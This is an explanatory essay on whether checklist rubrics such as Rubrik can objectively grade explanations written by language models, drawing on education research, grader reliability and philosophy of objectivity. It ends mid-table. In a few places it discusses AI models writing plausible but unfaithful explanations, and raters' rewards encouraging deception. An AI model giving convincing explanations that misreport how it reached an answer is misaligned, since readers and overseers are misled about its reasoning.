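# Can a Checklist Rubric Be an Objective Standard for Explanations Written by Language Models?

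## What are a rubric, an explanation and an objective standard?

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a piece of work, together with a rule for turning the judgements into a result. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays and science reports. Researchers now use them to mark the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they also want to mark the explanations that models give for their answers. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau et al., 2025) proposes a list of yes/no questions for this purpose, called Rubrik and meant for any task, and describes it as an "objective evaluation framework". Whether such a list is objective depends partly on evidence and partly on what "objective" means.

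Galvan-Sosa and colleagues give two explanations for the same answer to a multiple-choice question. The passage mentions that someone named Jack enjoys eating mozzarella in the morning, and option A is "Jack picks the cheese". One writer chooses A because of what the passage says about Jack and mozzarella, and the other because they are also called Jack and love cheese for breakfast.

Both writers chose the same option, wrote grammatical English and gave a reason. Almost anyone would prefer the explanation about mozzarella, and would naturally defend that preference by saying that a stranger's breakfast has no bearing on the Jack in the passage. This defence assumes the standard that a reason should bear on the question. Other people might care more about length, tone or whether a beginner could follow the explanation. Someone with thousands of explanations to mark has to decide which of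 these criteria count, and write the decision down.

### Marks, grades and checklists

IDEA's *Guiding Learning And Assessment Through Rubrics* (2021) lists three usual parts of a rubric: criteria, such as organisation; definitions of quality, such as "all ideas were presented in a logical order"; and a scoring system, which may use numbers or labels such as "novice" and "proficient".

These parts allow different ways of marking. With a holistic rubric, a rater (the person or program that applies the rubric) reads the breakfast explanation and gives it one overall mark, such as two out of five. This is quick, but nobody can tell from the mark what went wrong. With an analytic rubric, the rater marks each quality separately, giving perhaps five for grammar, four for clarity and one for evidence. A checklist divides the job further into yes-or-no questions. The rater might answer yes to "Does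 the explanation name the chosen option?" and "Does it give a reason?", but no to "Does the reason bear on the question?" *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, calls such rubrics "atomic" because the rater answers "whether" rather than "how much".

The verdict, which is the overall result for the explanation, depends on both the answers and the rule for combining them. With the same answers, the breakfast explanation fails if a single "no" is enough to fail, but passes if two "yes" answers out of three are enough to pass.

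Educators disagree about whether a checklist is a rubric. IDEA treats a simple checklist as less than a rubric because it lacks a scoring system and definitions of better and worse work. But East Carolina University points its teachers to an encyclopedia entry by J. D. Brown that lists the checklist as one of three types of rubric, and Chen and colleagues also count yes/no lists as rubrics. The stricter usage has some merit, since graded descriptions can show a student what the next level up looks like, which a row of ticks can't do. That matters less to a reader who only wants to know whether an explanation is any good. A list of yes/no questions with a rule for combining the answers is enough to produce a result for a piece of work, which is what a rubric has to do. In the wider usage, then, a checklist is a rubric whose criteria are all answered yes or no.

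### Two jobs for an explanation

People explain things to fill a gap in someone's knowledge or to make sense of a surprise. Rubrik concerns a narrower kind of explanation, the text a language model writes about why it picked one of several possible answers to a question.

An explanation may support an answer or report how the answer was reached, and it can easily do one without the other. If a student copies an answer from a neighbour and then writes out a flawless derivation when the teacher asks for working, the derivation supports the answer but is a false account of how the student got it. A student who guesses and writes "I guessed" gives an honest report but no support for the answer.

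The breakfast explanation illustrates the same point. If the writer really was named Jack and chose A because he likes cheese, the explanation accurately reports a bad reason. The mozzarella explanation gives a good reason, but a model could write it after picking A for a different reason, such as A having been the right answer to every sample question it was given.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues borrow a distinction from explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable. Introspective systems give explanations that reflect the internal process behind a decision, while justification systems give evidence for the decision. The field also calls an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately reports what led the model to its answer, and plausible to the extent that it, or the evidence in it, seems convincing to a reader.

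Plausibility is much easier to judge than faithfulness, since a reader needs only the text and some common sense, but it is also more likely to mislead. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues quote a definition by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg on which a plausible explanation is convincing "regardless of whether the model was correct" and regardless of whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using plausibility as a criterion for good explanations because it might encourage deception. If raters reward whatever convinces them, a system can do well by producing convincing explanations, whether or not they are true.

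How serious this worry is depends on what the explanation is for. When it is meant to support an answer, a reader can often check it, for example by confirming that the passage mentions mozzarella and that mozzarella is a cheese. When it is meant to report how the model reached its answer, the reader has nothing comparable to check, and finding the report convincing is very weak evidence that it is accurate. Researchers have to test its faithfulness by other means, such as experiments on the model.

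### Consistent and wrong

In measurement theory, reliability is how consistent a result is across raters and occasions, and validity is how well the result supports the conclusion someone draws from it.

A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is perfectly reliable. It is no good for finding out whether a person weighs seventy kilograms, but it is quite good for finding out whether they have lost weight since March, because the error cancels. Validity therefore depends on the conclusion being drawn, so we can't judge whether a scale or a checklist is valid without saying what we want to conclude from it.

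A bathroom scale can be checked against a better scale, but early investigators of temperature had no thermometer already known to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes their problem, drawing on work by the philosopher Hasok Chang. A thermometer turns the expansion of some substance into a temperature, and mercury, air and water give different readings between the freezing and boiling points of water. The investigators reasoned that two thermometers of the same type should at least agree with each other if that type is reliable, and air thermometers agreed best. This gave them a reliable instrument, but not necessarily the one that best tracked the real temperature.

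You can check a bathroom scale against a known weight, but there is no set of explanations with known quality to check a rubric against. The thermometer makers had a similar problem. Agreement between raters is the most readily available evidence, and it is useful because if two raters give opposite verdicts on the same explanation, at least one verdict is a poor guide to its quality. But raters can agree without measuring quality. If they score explanations by counting the words, they will agree almost every time, but their scores will only measure length.

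The rater can also be a language model, known as a model judge. Someone gives it the question, the explanation and a criterion, and it returns a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues describe a broad move towards such judges, which are attractive when there are thousands of explanations to mark. However, model judges make agreement harder to interpret. Agreement between two copies of one model shows that the judge is stable, but both copies share any error the model has.

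### Four senses of "objective"

To call something objective is, among other things, to ask for trust. The philosopher Heather Douglas (2013), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, hears "I endorse this and you should too" in every use of the word, and asks what else it carries. Douglas finds eight senses, all of them matters of degree, and argues that none reduces to any other. Four questions, drawn from this and related work, matter most for a marking scheme:

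- Can anyone follow the same procedure?
- Do different raters reach the same result?
- Is the result independent of one person's taste?
- Does the result track a property that the explanation really has?

Some philosophers would drop the word "objectivity" and keep the questions behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ian Hacking thinks talk of objectivity is more abstract than the questions that matter, which are whether someone has controlled particular sources of error.

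Douglas's example of a shared procedure is the multiple-choice test. Once the key exists, any marker gets the same score, because marking requires no judgment. A checklist is similar in that every rater asks the same questions and combines the answers by the same rule, but raters must still judge whether, for example, a reason bears on the question.

Theodore Porter (1996) argues in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* that professions adopt impersonal rules largely where outsiders distrust them. American accountants of the 1920s and 1930s wanted to offer expert opinions on the health of a firm, but regulators, worried about investors' confidence, pushed them to use standard categories instead. As Porter told Adam Florin in *The Greatest Number*, the hope behind such measures is that "any two experts would have come to the same result". People faced with large numbers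 of machine-written explanations, marked by strangers, would understandably want something similar.

But rules only settle disputes among people who accept the same rules. Porter describes a fight over a dam on the Kings River in California, where the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation each had a method for weighing benefits against costs. The two methods gave contradictory results, and the agencies fought publicly for more than a decade. Two groups with different checklists could have the same kind of dispute, even if each applied its own list without error.

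Agreement between raters is separate from the procedure they follow. Douglas points out that agreement is more impressive among people who rely on their own judgement than among people bound by a procedure, since those using their own judgement had more chances to disagree. This is awkward for checklists, because a stricter list makes raters agree more but makes their agreement weaker evidence about the explanation. Douglas also warns of the "group illusion", in which everyone agrees but is mistaken.

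Raters can also agree because they share a taste. If they all favour long, confident prose, their verdicts will match. Detachment, on Douglas's account, requires that no one let their wishes stand in for evidence. A checklist helps because a rater who has to answer a specific question has less room to reward a style they like. But the people who wrote the checklist had preferences too. A criterion against repetition favours readers who want brevity over beginners who want to hear things twice, and a rule about how many failures to allow reflects a view about which mistakes are worse. Douglas argues that rigid procedures in general remove individual judgement but leave values in the choice of inputs and thresholds.

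The last and most demanding sense of "objective" requires a result to get something right about its object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "objective" a success word when used this way. A sceptic may reply that explanations have no real quality to get right, only readers who like them or don't. Except when applied to remarks that only report someone's taste, that argument would also support conclusions that are clearly false.

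The height of the Eiffel Tower, 324 metres, depends on a convention about units but not on who measures it. Similarly, whether a reason supports an answer depends on the question and on what the reader knows, but the mozzarella supports option A whether or not a particular rater enjoys reading about it.

Finding out whether a result tracks such a property requires more than one line of evidence. Douglas gives the example of birdwatchers, who trust an identification more when plumage and song both point to the same species, provided the two clues are independent. We also have to decide which property to track. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, for example, do not intend Rubrik to judge whether explanations are true.

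Scientific American's *The Ideal of Objectivity* describes the widest gap among these senses, between what anyone applying the method could see and what the world is really like. An invented checklist shows how wide this gap can get. Suppose an explanation passes if it names an option, contains the word "because", has fewer than thirty words and repeats at least one word from the passage. Anyone could apply this list, and so could a short computer program, without relying on a rater's taste.

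The mozzarella explanation passes, and so does the breakfast explanation, which names option A, contains "because", is short enough and repeats the word "Jack". "Mozzarella is a cheese and Jack likes it, so A" fails, since it doesn't contain "because". The procedure is as objective as a multiple-choice key, but its verdicts have almost nothing to do with whether the reasons support the answer.

A better question, such as "does the evidence support the answer?", would distinguish the mozzarella example from the breakfast one. But answering it requires judgement, which the crude list had removed, and competent raters may well disagree on harder material, such as whether an essay shows intermediate English. Douglas quotes Porter, who thought that quantification imposes order only because it is allowed to "leave out much of what is difficult or obscure", but the difficult part of an explanation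 is often what makes it better than another.

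## How do teachers grade explanations with rubrics, and what was missing outside science?

Science teachers regularly decide whether a student's evidence supports their answer, and many use a rubric to do it. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues cite one of these rubrics as an example of what they wanted for language models. In a classroom, though, good marking depends on more than the rubric.

### Claim, evidence and reasoning

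In *Assessing middle school students' content knowledge and reasoning through written scientific explanations*, McNeill and Krajcik split an explanation into a claim, evidence and reasoning. The claim answers the question. The evidence is the data that support the claim, which should be appropriate (relevant to the problem) and sufficient (more than one piece). The reasoning justifies counting those data as evidence, often with a scientific principle.

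A grader gives the claim, the evidence and the reasoning each a 0, 1 or 2. A claim gets 0 if it is missing or inaccurate, 1 if it is accurate but incomplete, and 2 if it is accurate and complete. The levels for evidence and reasoning follow the same pattern.

In one of their tasks, seventh-grade students use data on four liquids to work out whether any of them are the same substance. Students can tell that liquids 1 and 4 are, because they have the same density, colour and melting point, which don't depend on the amount of liquid. Their masses differ, but mass does depend on the amount, so it doesn't help identify the substance.

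The general rubric isn't specific enough to mark this task. "Sufficient" evidence could mean two matching properties or three, and a grader who doesn't remember the chemistry might wrongly count mass as one of them. McNeill and Krajcik therefore rewrite the rubric for each assignment. The table gives the requirements for full marks in the general version, in the liquids task and in a biology task. In the biology task, animal A burrows and eats grass. Animal B, a large animal that eats small animals, moves into the grassland where A lives, and students explain how the two are related.

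| Part | General version | Liquids | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Accurate and complete | Liquids 1 and 4 are the same substance | A and B are prey and predator |
| Evidence | Appropriate and sufficient | Density, melting point and colour all match | A's population fell when B arrived; A and B eat different food; B eats animals like A |
| Reasoning | Links evidence to claim through sufficient scientific principles | All three are properties, and samples of the same substance have the same properties | Predators eat prey, and a newly arrived predator can sharply reduce the prey population |

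To prepare a rubric, McNeill and Krajcik start from a national science standard, pick out the idea they want to test, and consider what students need to know beforehand and what they tend to misunderstand. Then they write the question and decide what a complete answer would contain.

For example, in one answer to the liquids question, a student correctly claimed that liquids 1 and 4 are the same substance. As evidence, he wrote that "Liquid 1 and liquid 4 have the same density and melting point", but he didn't mention colour. He also tried to explain the difference in mass, suggesting that there could be "more water in Liquid 1 than Liquid 4" or that the container could be larger.

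McNeill and Krajcik give the claim a 2. The evidence gets a 1 because both properties the student cites are relevant but the third is missing. The reasoning gets a 0 because nothing in the answer connects having the same properties with being the same substance. If the student had repeated the matching properties and added that they show the liquids are the same, he could have got a 1 for reasoning. The two answers differ only slightly, and another grader might think the original already implied that connection.

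The three scores are more useful to a teacher than their total. This student scored three out of six, but a student with a vague claim, incomplete evidence and incomplete reasoning would get the same total and need different help. McNeill and Krajcik also let the number of levels vary. They have marked the same task with four levels for evidence, which separates students who found two properties from those who found one, and they note that a more detailed rubric takes longer to mark with.

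### How far graders agree

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues say that rubrics like this one provide "clear, consistent, and objective sets of criteria". Consistency is the easiest of these qualities to test, and some of the most useful figures come from law exams. Nagl (2026) gathers several of them in *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading written legal answers.

In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. Reliability, the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the essays, was .58 for a single professor's grades and .96 for the mean of all 17 professors' grades.

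The .96 is roughly what averaging would produce anyway, so it doesn't show that the professors agreed. If one grader has reliability *r*, the mean of *k* similar graders has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = .58 and *k* = 17, this comes to .96. Averaging largely cancels out the professors' individual quirks, but a student is normally graded by one professor, whose quirks still affect the grade.

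Averaging also doesn't remove bias that the graders share. Nagl cites studies in which grades rose with the length of the answer, legible handwriting and legal jargon.

The German figures look worse, but they measure the gap between the highest and lowest grades for the same script, which tends to widen as more people grade. Each of 15 scripts from a beginners' mock exam went to 15 or 16 graders, who had a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. On a scale from 0 to 18, the gap averaged 6.47 points. If the grades followed a bell curve, two graders picked at random would differ by about two points on average, which is still enough to matter to a student near the pass mark.

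So neither the American professors nor these German graders had a rubric. Nagl reports another German mock exam, in public law, where the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 points with one. A point scheme is a rubric that sets out what each part of the expected answer is worth. The improvement is large, but it comes from two groups and a single exam, and a spread of almost three points remains. Law answers run to many pages, so graders would probably disagree less about a few sentences on liquids.

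Evidence from other subjects supports this. Nagl reports that a 2007 review by Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby found that rubrics raise agreement between raters, especially when raters score the criteria separately, when the rubric is specific to the task, and when raters also get examples or training. If so, the liquids version of McNeill and Krajcik's rubric should produce more agreement than the general version they derived it from.

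Rubrics have many critics in education. In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) examined the evidence behind criticisms in 93 passages from 27 publications. With a few exceptions, they found the evidence neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or their own experience, and many assumed that teachers use rubrics only for high-stakes tests or final grades.

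That is a fair complaint about the critics, but the weakness of their evidence doesn't show that rubrics work. Some of the replies are also less reassuring than they seem. One objection is that no list of criteria is complete or precise. The review's answer, as summarised in Campbell and Bokhove's *Revitalising rubrics*, is that this objection rests mostly on anecdotal evidence from the education researcher Royce Sadler, whereas more empirical work found that assessors tend to judge a piece as a whole and bring in the criteria afterwards. But if assessors decide on a grade first and fill in the rubric later, the criteria did not produce the grade, and two assessors could submit matching rubrics because they had the same overall impression.

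### What supports a rubric in schools

Written criteria alone are often not enough to make graders agree. Nagl cites studies in which raters with a shared rubric differed in severity and interpreted the same criteria differently. Schools and exam boards have several ways to deal with this.

One approach is to supply exemplars, which are sample answers with agreed marks. A grader who is unsure what "sufficient" means can compare the answer with a sample that experienced graders found sufficient. Guidance on human scoring from ETS, the American testing organisation, covers consensus scores for exemplars and recommends including unusual answers. This is sensible because graders need little help with typical ones. Some evidence for the approach comes from primary schools. In *Benchmark rating procedure best of both worlds*, researchers at Utrecht found that rating pupils' texts with benchmarks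 was associated with less variation between raters, and the ratings still converged with holistic and analytic ones.

In training, graders practice applying the criteria by marking the same scripts, comparing results and discussing the differences before they mark real ones. Exam boards can also include scripts with known scores among the real ones, to catch graders who become harsher or more lenient as they go.

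Moderation is when graders review one another's marks against the shared standard. Nagl cites a study of law marking in which shared criteria without moderation did not make the marks consistent.

In double marking, two people grade each script independently, and a third may settle large differences. By the formula for averages, two graders like the American professors would have a joint reliability of about .73, and it would take seven to reach .9. The second grader shouldn't see the first grade, because graders tend to move towards a grade they have seen, which makes their agreement look better without adding much information.

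All of this takes time and money, so a teacher with thirty science reports to grade rarely does most of it. An exam board's reliability figure reflects the training and checking as well as the rubric, so someone who borrows only the rubric shouldn't expect to get the same figure.

### Was there really no such rubric?

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues write that the practices of education "are not currently being used beyond education". They add that no equivalent rubric exists for language models' explanations on various tasks outside science.

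The remark about education is too strong, because their own paper describes a framework used outside education that is effectively a rubric, though not called one. The framework, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, is for judging translations. It has seven main types of error, including terminology, accuracy and style, and divides these into narrower ones. Researchers have given it to human evaluators and to language models.

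The claim about explanations is better supported, although researchers already had many criteria. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues cite a survey of twenty years of research on computer-generated text, in which fluency, appropriateness and clarity were among the most common criteria. People who build AI tutors have their own criteria, such as whether a reply identifies a student's mistake without giving away the answer.

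Other criteria apply to explanations that highlight the words that led to a model's answer. The highlighted words are sufficient if they are enough on their own, and comprehensive if they cover everything that mattered. In the example of Jack and the cheese, "Jack" and "mozzarella" are sufficient if a model that sees only those words still picks option A. Researchers can test this by running the model again, but the test is hard to apply to a paragraph of prose.

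In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) groups the qualities that researchers look for in explanations into plausibility, faithfulness and utility. Utility is whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal. Sun concludes that no single measure is enough for every task and application.

A list of qualities isn't yet a rubric, because a rater who has to judge "clarity" must first decide what clarity is, and two raters may decide differently. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left clarity out of their own list because they thought it too vague. They point out that people who evaluate generated text usually lack specific training and have to choose the exact criteria themselves.

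Other rubrics had much more precise criteria, but each covered only one question. According to Nagl, tests of legal AI have converged since 2025 on a design in which an expert writes a rubric for each task and a model judge checks answers against it. For one Chinese legal benchmark, each item took an expert about three hours to prepare, including the rubric. CUBE, the dataset that Galvan-Sosa and colleagues built to test their checklist, draws on 4,000 questions. Preparing that many would take 1,200 hours even if each took a tenth as long as a legal item.

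The gap was therefore narrower than the paper suggests, but researchers still lacked a general instrument for grading explanations. Such an instrument would define each criterion, set a fixed procedure for reaching a verdict and be tested to see whether raters could use it consistently. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues proposed to fill this gap with Rubrik's yes/no questions.

### A later checklist with four questions

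A checklist from 2026 can't count against a claim made in 2025, but it gives some idea of how hard the gap is to fill. Radmehr, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *ClickSight*, had language models interpret logs of students' actions in two learning programs, a virtual pharmacy and a chemistry simulation. In the simulation, a model might write that a student varied the concentration of a solution while keeping everything else fixed, and so followed the strategy of controlling variables. Raters answer four yes/no questions about each such assessment:

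- Completeness: does the text assess whether the student followed the strategy?
- Correctness: does the assessment match the label already known to be right?
- Justifiedness: do actions that the student really took support the assessment?
- Comprehensibility: is the text clear, grammatical and free of technical codes?

The overall score is the share of assessments that pass on all four.

Two experts independently marked 30 interpretations by GPT-5. They agreed perfectly on completeness and comprehensibility. On correctness and justifiedness, their average agreement was at least .85 by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Radmehr and colleagues then used a smaller model as a judge. Its agreement with the experts was at least .70 on every criterion, but they seem to have measured this on the same interpretations they used to calibrate it, so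 these figures are probably too high.

These figures are high for a short checklist. But in the full evaluation, all of GPT-5's interpretations passed on completeness and comprehensibility, so those criteria did not separate better interpretations from worse ones. The interpretations differed in correctness and justifiedness, and judging either one required preparation specific to the task. For correctness, the researchers used labels from rule-based detectors that earlier studies had developed for each program. For justifiedness, experts had to write down what would count as good evidence for each strategy.

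Scoring these two criteria separately was useful. In the chemistry simulation, the full ClickSight method with GPT-5 got the student's level right in about 82% of cases and justified its assessment in about 84%, but only about 74% of cases met every criterion. In some cases, the model misjudged the student and supported the mistake with things the student had actually done. Some other models had the opposite problem. One large open model got the level right in 81% of cases but gave adequate evidence in only 51%.

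ClickSight is therefore closer to McNeill and Krajcik's rubric than to a checklist that works for any task. Its criteria are general, but some can't be applied until experts add specific content. Its authors have tried it in only two programs.

### What a teacher has that other raters lack

A teacher marking the liquids task can rely on an agreed curriculum, which specifies that a complete answer mentions three properties and one principle. The question about Jack has a right answer, but no curriculum specifies what an explanation of it must contain. One rater might insist on the step that mozzarella is a cheese, while another might find it too obvious to mention.

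An agreed list can also be unfair to someone who reasons well in an unexpected way, while a rater without a list is free to accept a good reason that nobody foresaw. German law forbids examiners to mark a defensible and consistently argued answer as wrong just because it departs from the model solution. Nagl found no tests of whether automatic graders of legal answers follow this rule.

The teacher also knows the learner. The liquids rubric includes the statement that the liquids "are like the fat and soap we used in class" as an example of poor reasoning. A teacher who was there knows which lesson the student means and what the student failed to learn from it, but the remark would baffle an outsider. No student wrote a model's explanation, so a rater has no previous lessons to help interpret it and has to imagine a reader and guess what that reader already knows.

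A teacher can ask a student about an ambiguous answer. McNeill and Krajcik treat the student's remark about "more water" as a scientific error, because adding water to one liquid would change its composition and density. But the student may have used "water" loosely to mean "liquid". If so, he was right that a larger sample has more mass. They suggest asking him whether mass matters for deciding if two liquids are the same, and why, and his reply would probably resolve the ambiguity.

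A rater who has only stored explanations can't do this. Someone could ask the model, but its reply would be new text and might not accurately describe what led to the original explanation.

Finally, McNeill and Krajcik want the writer to improve. They consider "good work" and "needs more detail" poor feedback, and would rather tell this student that he did well on density and melting point and should now think about colour. If the 0 for reasoning was a little harsh, the teacher can correct that in the conversation that follows. Defenders of rubrics in education rely heavily on this use. Campbell and Bokhove conclude that the criticisms that remain after Panadero and Jonsson's review largely disappear when teachers use rubrics to help students learn rather than to grade them.

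Galvan-Sosa and colleagues designed Rubrik for evaluators to use in judging finished explanations. The people and models who write the explanations are never shown it.

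## How does a checklist for explanations of any task work?

Rubrik has thirteen yes/no questions. The rater reads one explanation at a time and uses the answers to assign it a type (commentary, justification, argument or "none"). Unless the type is "none", the rater also uses the answers to judge whether the explanation is good or bad.

Before marking, the rater has to settle the context, meaning the task, audience and purpose of the explanations. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues call this requirement a turning point in their design. They arrived at it while trying to define good word choice, which depends on context because wording that suits a researcher may baffle a child. In their trial, the tasks were multiple-choice questions, the audience was researchers who study how computers process language, and the purpose was to help readers understand why the writer chose an answer.

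The people who wrote the explanations had to guess who the audience was. In a survey afterwards, some said they had written for researchers or students, one said they had written for a general reader, and one was frustrated that the intended audience was unclear. An explanation that spelled out every step for a student could therefore fail with a rater who had a researcher in mind.

### Three nested types

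In a commentary, the writer states the answer they chose (the "action") and gives a reason. A justification also includes evidence. An argument has all of these plus emotional appeals or qualifiers, which express the writer's attitude, including hedges ("presumably") and boosters ("undeniably").

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues call these necessary parts "components" and the qualities that make an explanation good "dimensions". Each type inherits the components and dimensions of the types below it. They write this as Commentary ⊆ Justification ⊆ Argument, which is true of the lists of requirements. The sets of explanations are nested in the opposite order, because anything that meets the requirements for an argument also meets those for a justification, but not vice versa.

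| Type | Criterion | Kind | Question, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentary | Action | Component | Does the explanation make clear which answer the writer chose? |
| | Reason | Component | Does it give some rationale for the choice? |
| | Grammaticality | Dimension | Is it free of language errors, apart from small typos that don't hinder understanding? |
| | Word choice | Dimension | Does the language suit the context, and are the sentences well formed? |
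| | Cohesion | Dimension | Do linking words and repeated terms connect the sentences properly? |
| | Conciseness | Dimension | Is it free of redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary sentences? |
| | Appropriateness | Dimension | Does it fit the culture and expectations of the context? |
| | Coherence | Dimension | Do the ideas follow from one another and make sense as a whole? |
| Justification | Evidence | Component | Does it offer concrete support, from the question or from general knowledge? |
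| | Plausibility | Dimension | Does the evidence fit with human reasoning and what people know about the world? |
| Argument | Emotional appeals | Component | Does it use vivid or emotional language to stir the reader's feelings? |
| | Qualifiers | Component | Does it use hedges, boosters or other signs of the writer's attitude? |
| | Stance clarity | Dimension | Do the appeals or qualifiers make the writer's feelings about the task clear? |

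Emotional appeals and qualifiers count as a single component, although the rater answers a question about each. The paper's example of a clear stance, which calls a text "undeniably of a low English level", has a booster ("undeniably") but no emotional language, so one of the two is presumably enough.

The three types come from Aristotle's account of persuasion through logos (what is true), ethos (the speaker's credibility) and pathos (the audience's emotions). Galvan-Sosa and colleagues link reasons to logos, evidence to ethos and emotional appeals to pathos. The link between evidence and ethos is strange, because the fact that Jack enjoys mozzarella supports the answer "Jack picks the cheese" whether or not the person pointing it out is credible.

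They also connect the types to goals, with commentaries and justifications supposed to help the reader understand a decision and arguments supposed to persuade. But raters see only the text, and a few words are weak evidence of what the writer wanted. Five of the six people who answered the survey said they had aimed to explain why they made a choice, which is the goal of a commentary. Yet most of the explanations people wrote counted as justifications.

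In Rubrik, a hedge such as "probably" can make a justification count as an argument, which then has to pass the question about stance. But someone who hedges may just be unsure, not trying to persuade, so honestly admitting doubt can give an explanation an extra way to fail.

### Where the rater stops

The rater works upwards from the commentary, checking first for the components of each type and then for its dimensions:

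1. If the action or the reason is missing, the type is "none" and the rater stops.
2. If the explanation fails any of the six commentary dimensions, it is a bad commentary and the rater stops.
3. If it has no evidence, it is a good commentary and the rater stops.
4. If the evidence is implausible, it is a bad justification and the rater stops.
5. If it has no emotional appeals or qualifiers, it is a good justification and the rater stops.
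6. Otherwise it is an argument, which is good if the writer's stance is clear and bad if it isn't.

The checklist has seven possible results, which are not ordered from worst to best. For example, a bad justification passes every test that a good commentary passes, then fails a further test that isn't applied to the good commentary.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues use the breakfast explanation as their example of implausible evidence. If it passes the six commentary dimensions, it counts as a bad justification. But if the writer deletes the part about their name and tastes and writes only that A is the most natural answer, it could count as a good commentary, which is a better verdict even though the explanation now gives the reader less information.

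This result is partly justified, because bad evidence can mislead a reader, while an explanation with no evidence is at least plainly unsupported. But the shortened version hides the writer's poor reasoning, which the reader can see in the breakfast explanation.

### Luke and the sheep's brains

One question in the trial asks the writer to identify the logical fallacy in a story from seven options. Luke doesn't want to eat his sheep's brains with chopped liver and sprouts, so his father tells him to think of starving children in a poor country. The answer is D, appeal to emotion. The same story appears on the *appeal to emotion* page of the website Your Logical Fallacy Is.

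Galvan-Sosa and colleagues compare two explanations that both choose D. According to the first, which we can call the irrelevance explanation, the reason given to Luke is subjective, has nothing to do with his taste in food or any benefit to him, and isn't valid. This is a good commentary. According to the second, the guilt explanation, the statement tries to get Luke to eat by making him feel guilty, which is an appeal to emotion and not a logical argument. This explanation also repeats the full menu and the description of the children, so it fails on conciseness and is a bad commentary.

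The guilt explanation is arguably the better of the two, even though it repeats the chopped liver detail, which the reader has just seen in the question. Your Logical Fallacy Is defines the fallacy as manipulating someone's emotions "in place of a valid or compelling argument", and the guilt explanation describes the father doing almost exactly that. The irrelevance explanation never mentions emotion, so it would work just as well if the father had said that a famous footballer loves sheep's brains, which would be a different fallacy.

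None of Rubrik's questions directly tests for this weakness. A scheme for judging explanations of commonsense questions, in *Diagnostic Evaluation of LLMs' Commonsense Reasoning Abilities* (Brassard, 2025), comes closer. It includes a criterion for whether the explanation supports the same answer that the model gave. A rater who couldn't see the letter D might well struggle to work out which fallacy the irrelevance explanation describes.

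The irrelevance explanation ends by saying that the reason isn't valid, which adds little to the sentence before it. The conciseness question is about redundant sentences, so a strict rater could fail this explanation too.

The guilt explanation fails on conciseness, so the rater never asks whether it contains evidence. It probably does, since the father's attempt to make Luke feel guilty is concrete information from the question. If the writer cut the menu and the description of the children, the rater would go on to the evidence question, and the explanation's type could change to good justification even though its evidence stayed the same.

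The type therefore depends partly on quality. "Good commentary" means that the rater looked for evidence and found none, but an explanation rated "bad commentary" may contain some. Counting commentaries therefore doesn't show how often models support their answers with evidence.

The same rule can make it hard to see what raters disagree about. Suppose one rater tolerates the repeated menu and calls the guilt explanation a justification, while another doesn't and calls it a commentary. They disagree about the length, though their labels suggest they disagree about the evidence. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues recognise that raters can assign different types solely because they answer differently on the six commentary dimensions.

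Researchers could easily fix this by using the component answers to assign an explanation's type and the dimension answers to assign its verdict. The guilt explanation would then be a bad justification, which describes it more accurately. A language model acting as the rater already gives the answers this requires, because it is instructed to answer all thirteen questions at once, including the evidence question for an explanation that isn't concise.

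### The design choices

Dawson's *Assessment rubrics* (2017) identifies fourteen decisions that make one rubric different from another. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues state their choices for ten, including who may see the rubric, how many levels of quality it has and how much expertise it requires.

Dawson's framework is closer to a list of things to decide and report than to a set of best practices, which is how Rubrik's designers describe it. Dawson offers it to make discussions of rubrics more precise and research on them easier to repeat. There is little evidence about which decisions are best. Ellison (2026), in *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking*, used the framework to compare 63 studies from higher education, and found that the studies described their rubrics too inconsistently to establish whether any design works well everywhere. Readers can use the framework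 to see more easily what Rubrik's designers chose, but not to determine whether those choices were good.

They chose two levels of quality, good and bad, to test the rubric in its simplest form. They would eventually like a graded scale, but think developing a valid and reliable one needs considerably more research.

Hiding the rubric from the writers makes sense for a study of how people and models explain things without being told what raters want. For the same reason, the guide for human writers contained sample questions and answers but no sample explanations.

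The secrecy was only partial, though. The models were told to begin with "The right answer is" and continue with "Because", which almost guarantees a yes on the action and makes a missing reason unlikely. They were also told not to merely paraphrase or include what was already in the question, which is close to the conciseness criterion. The researchers made sure that human writers used complete sentences rather than disjointed notes, which the rubric gives as an example of poor word choice.

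A rubric is also hard to keep secret after publication. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues presented Rubrik at a major computational linguistics conference in July 2025 and released the rubric and code. Anyone can now paste the questions into a prompt and ask a model to satisfy them. The designers warn that people could misuse Rubrik to produce deliberately misleading explanations.

Finally, they wanted a rubric simple enough for anyone to use. The question about the action is probably simple enough, but the one about qualifiers refers to "hedges, boosters, attitude markers, self-mentions, or engagement markers", terms that many people who can recognise a good explanation have never heard. Both people who applied Rubrik in the trial were experts, so it couldn't show whether beginners would be able to use the rubric.

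### What the list leaves out

To choose the dimensions, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues searched research on language, education, cognitive science and automatic text generation for qualities that people look for in explanations and persuasive writing. They found 26. Seven are in Rubrik under their original names, and the designers coined the eighth, stance clarity, themselves. The other nineteen are missing, for the following reasons:

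| Qualities left out | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Fidelity, consistency, transparency, interpretability | They concern the internal workings of AI models, which is too specific for a general rubric |
| Clarity | Too vague |
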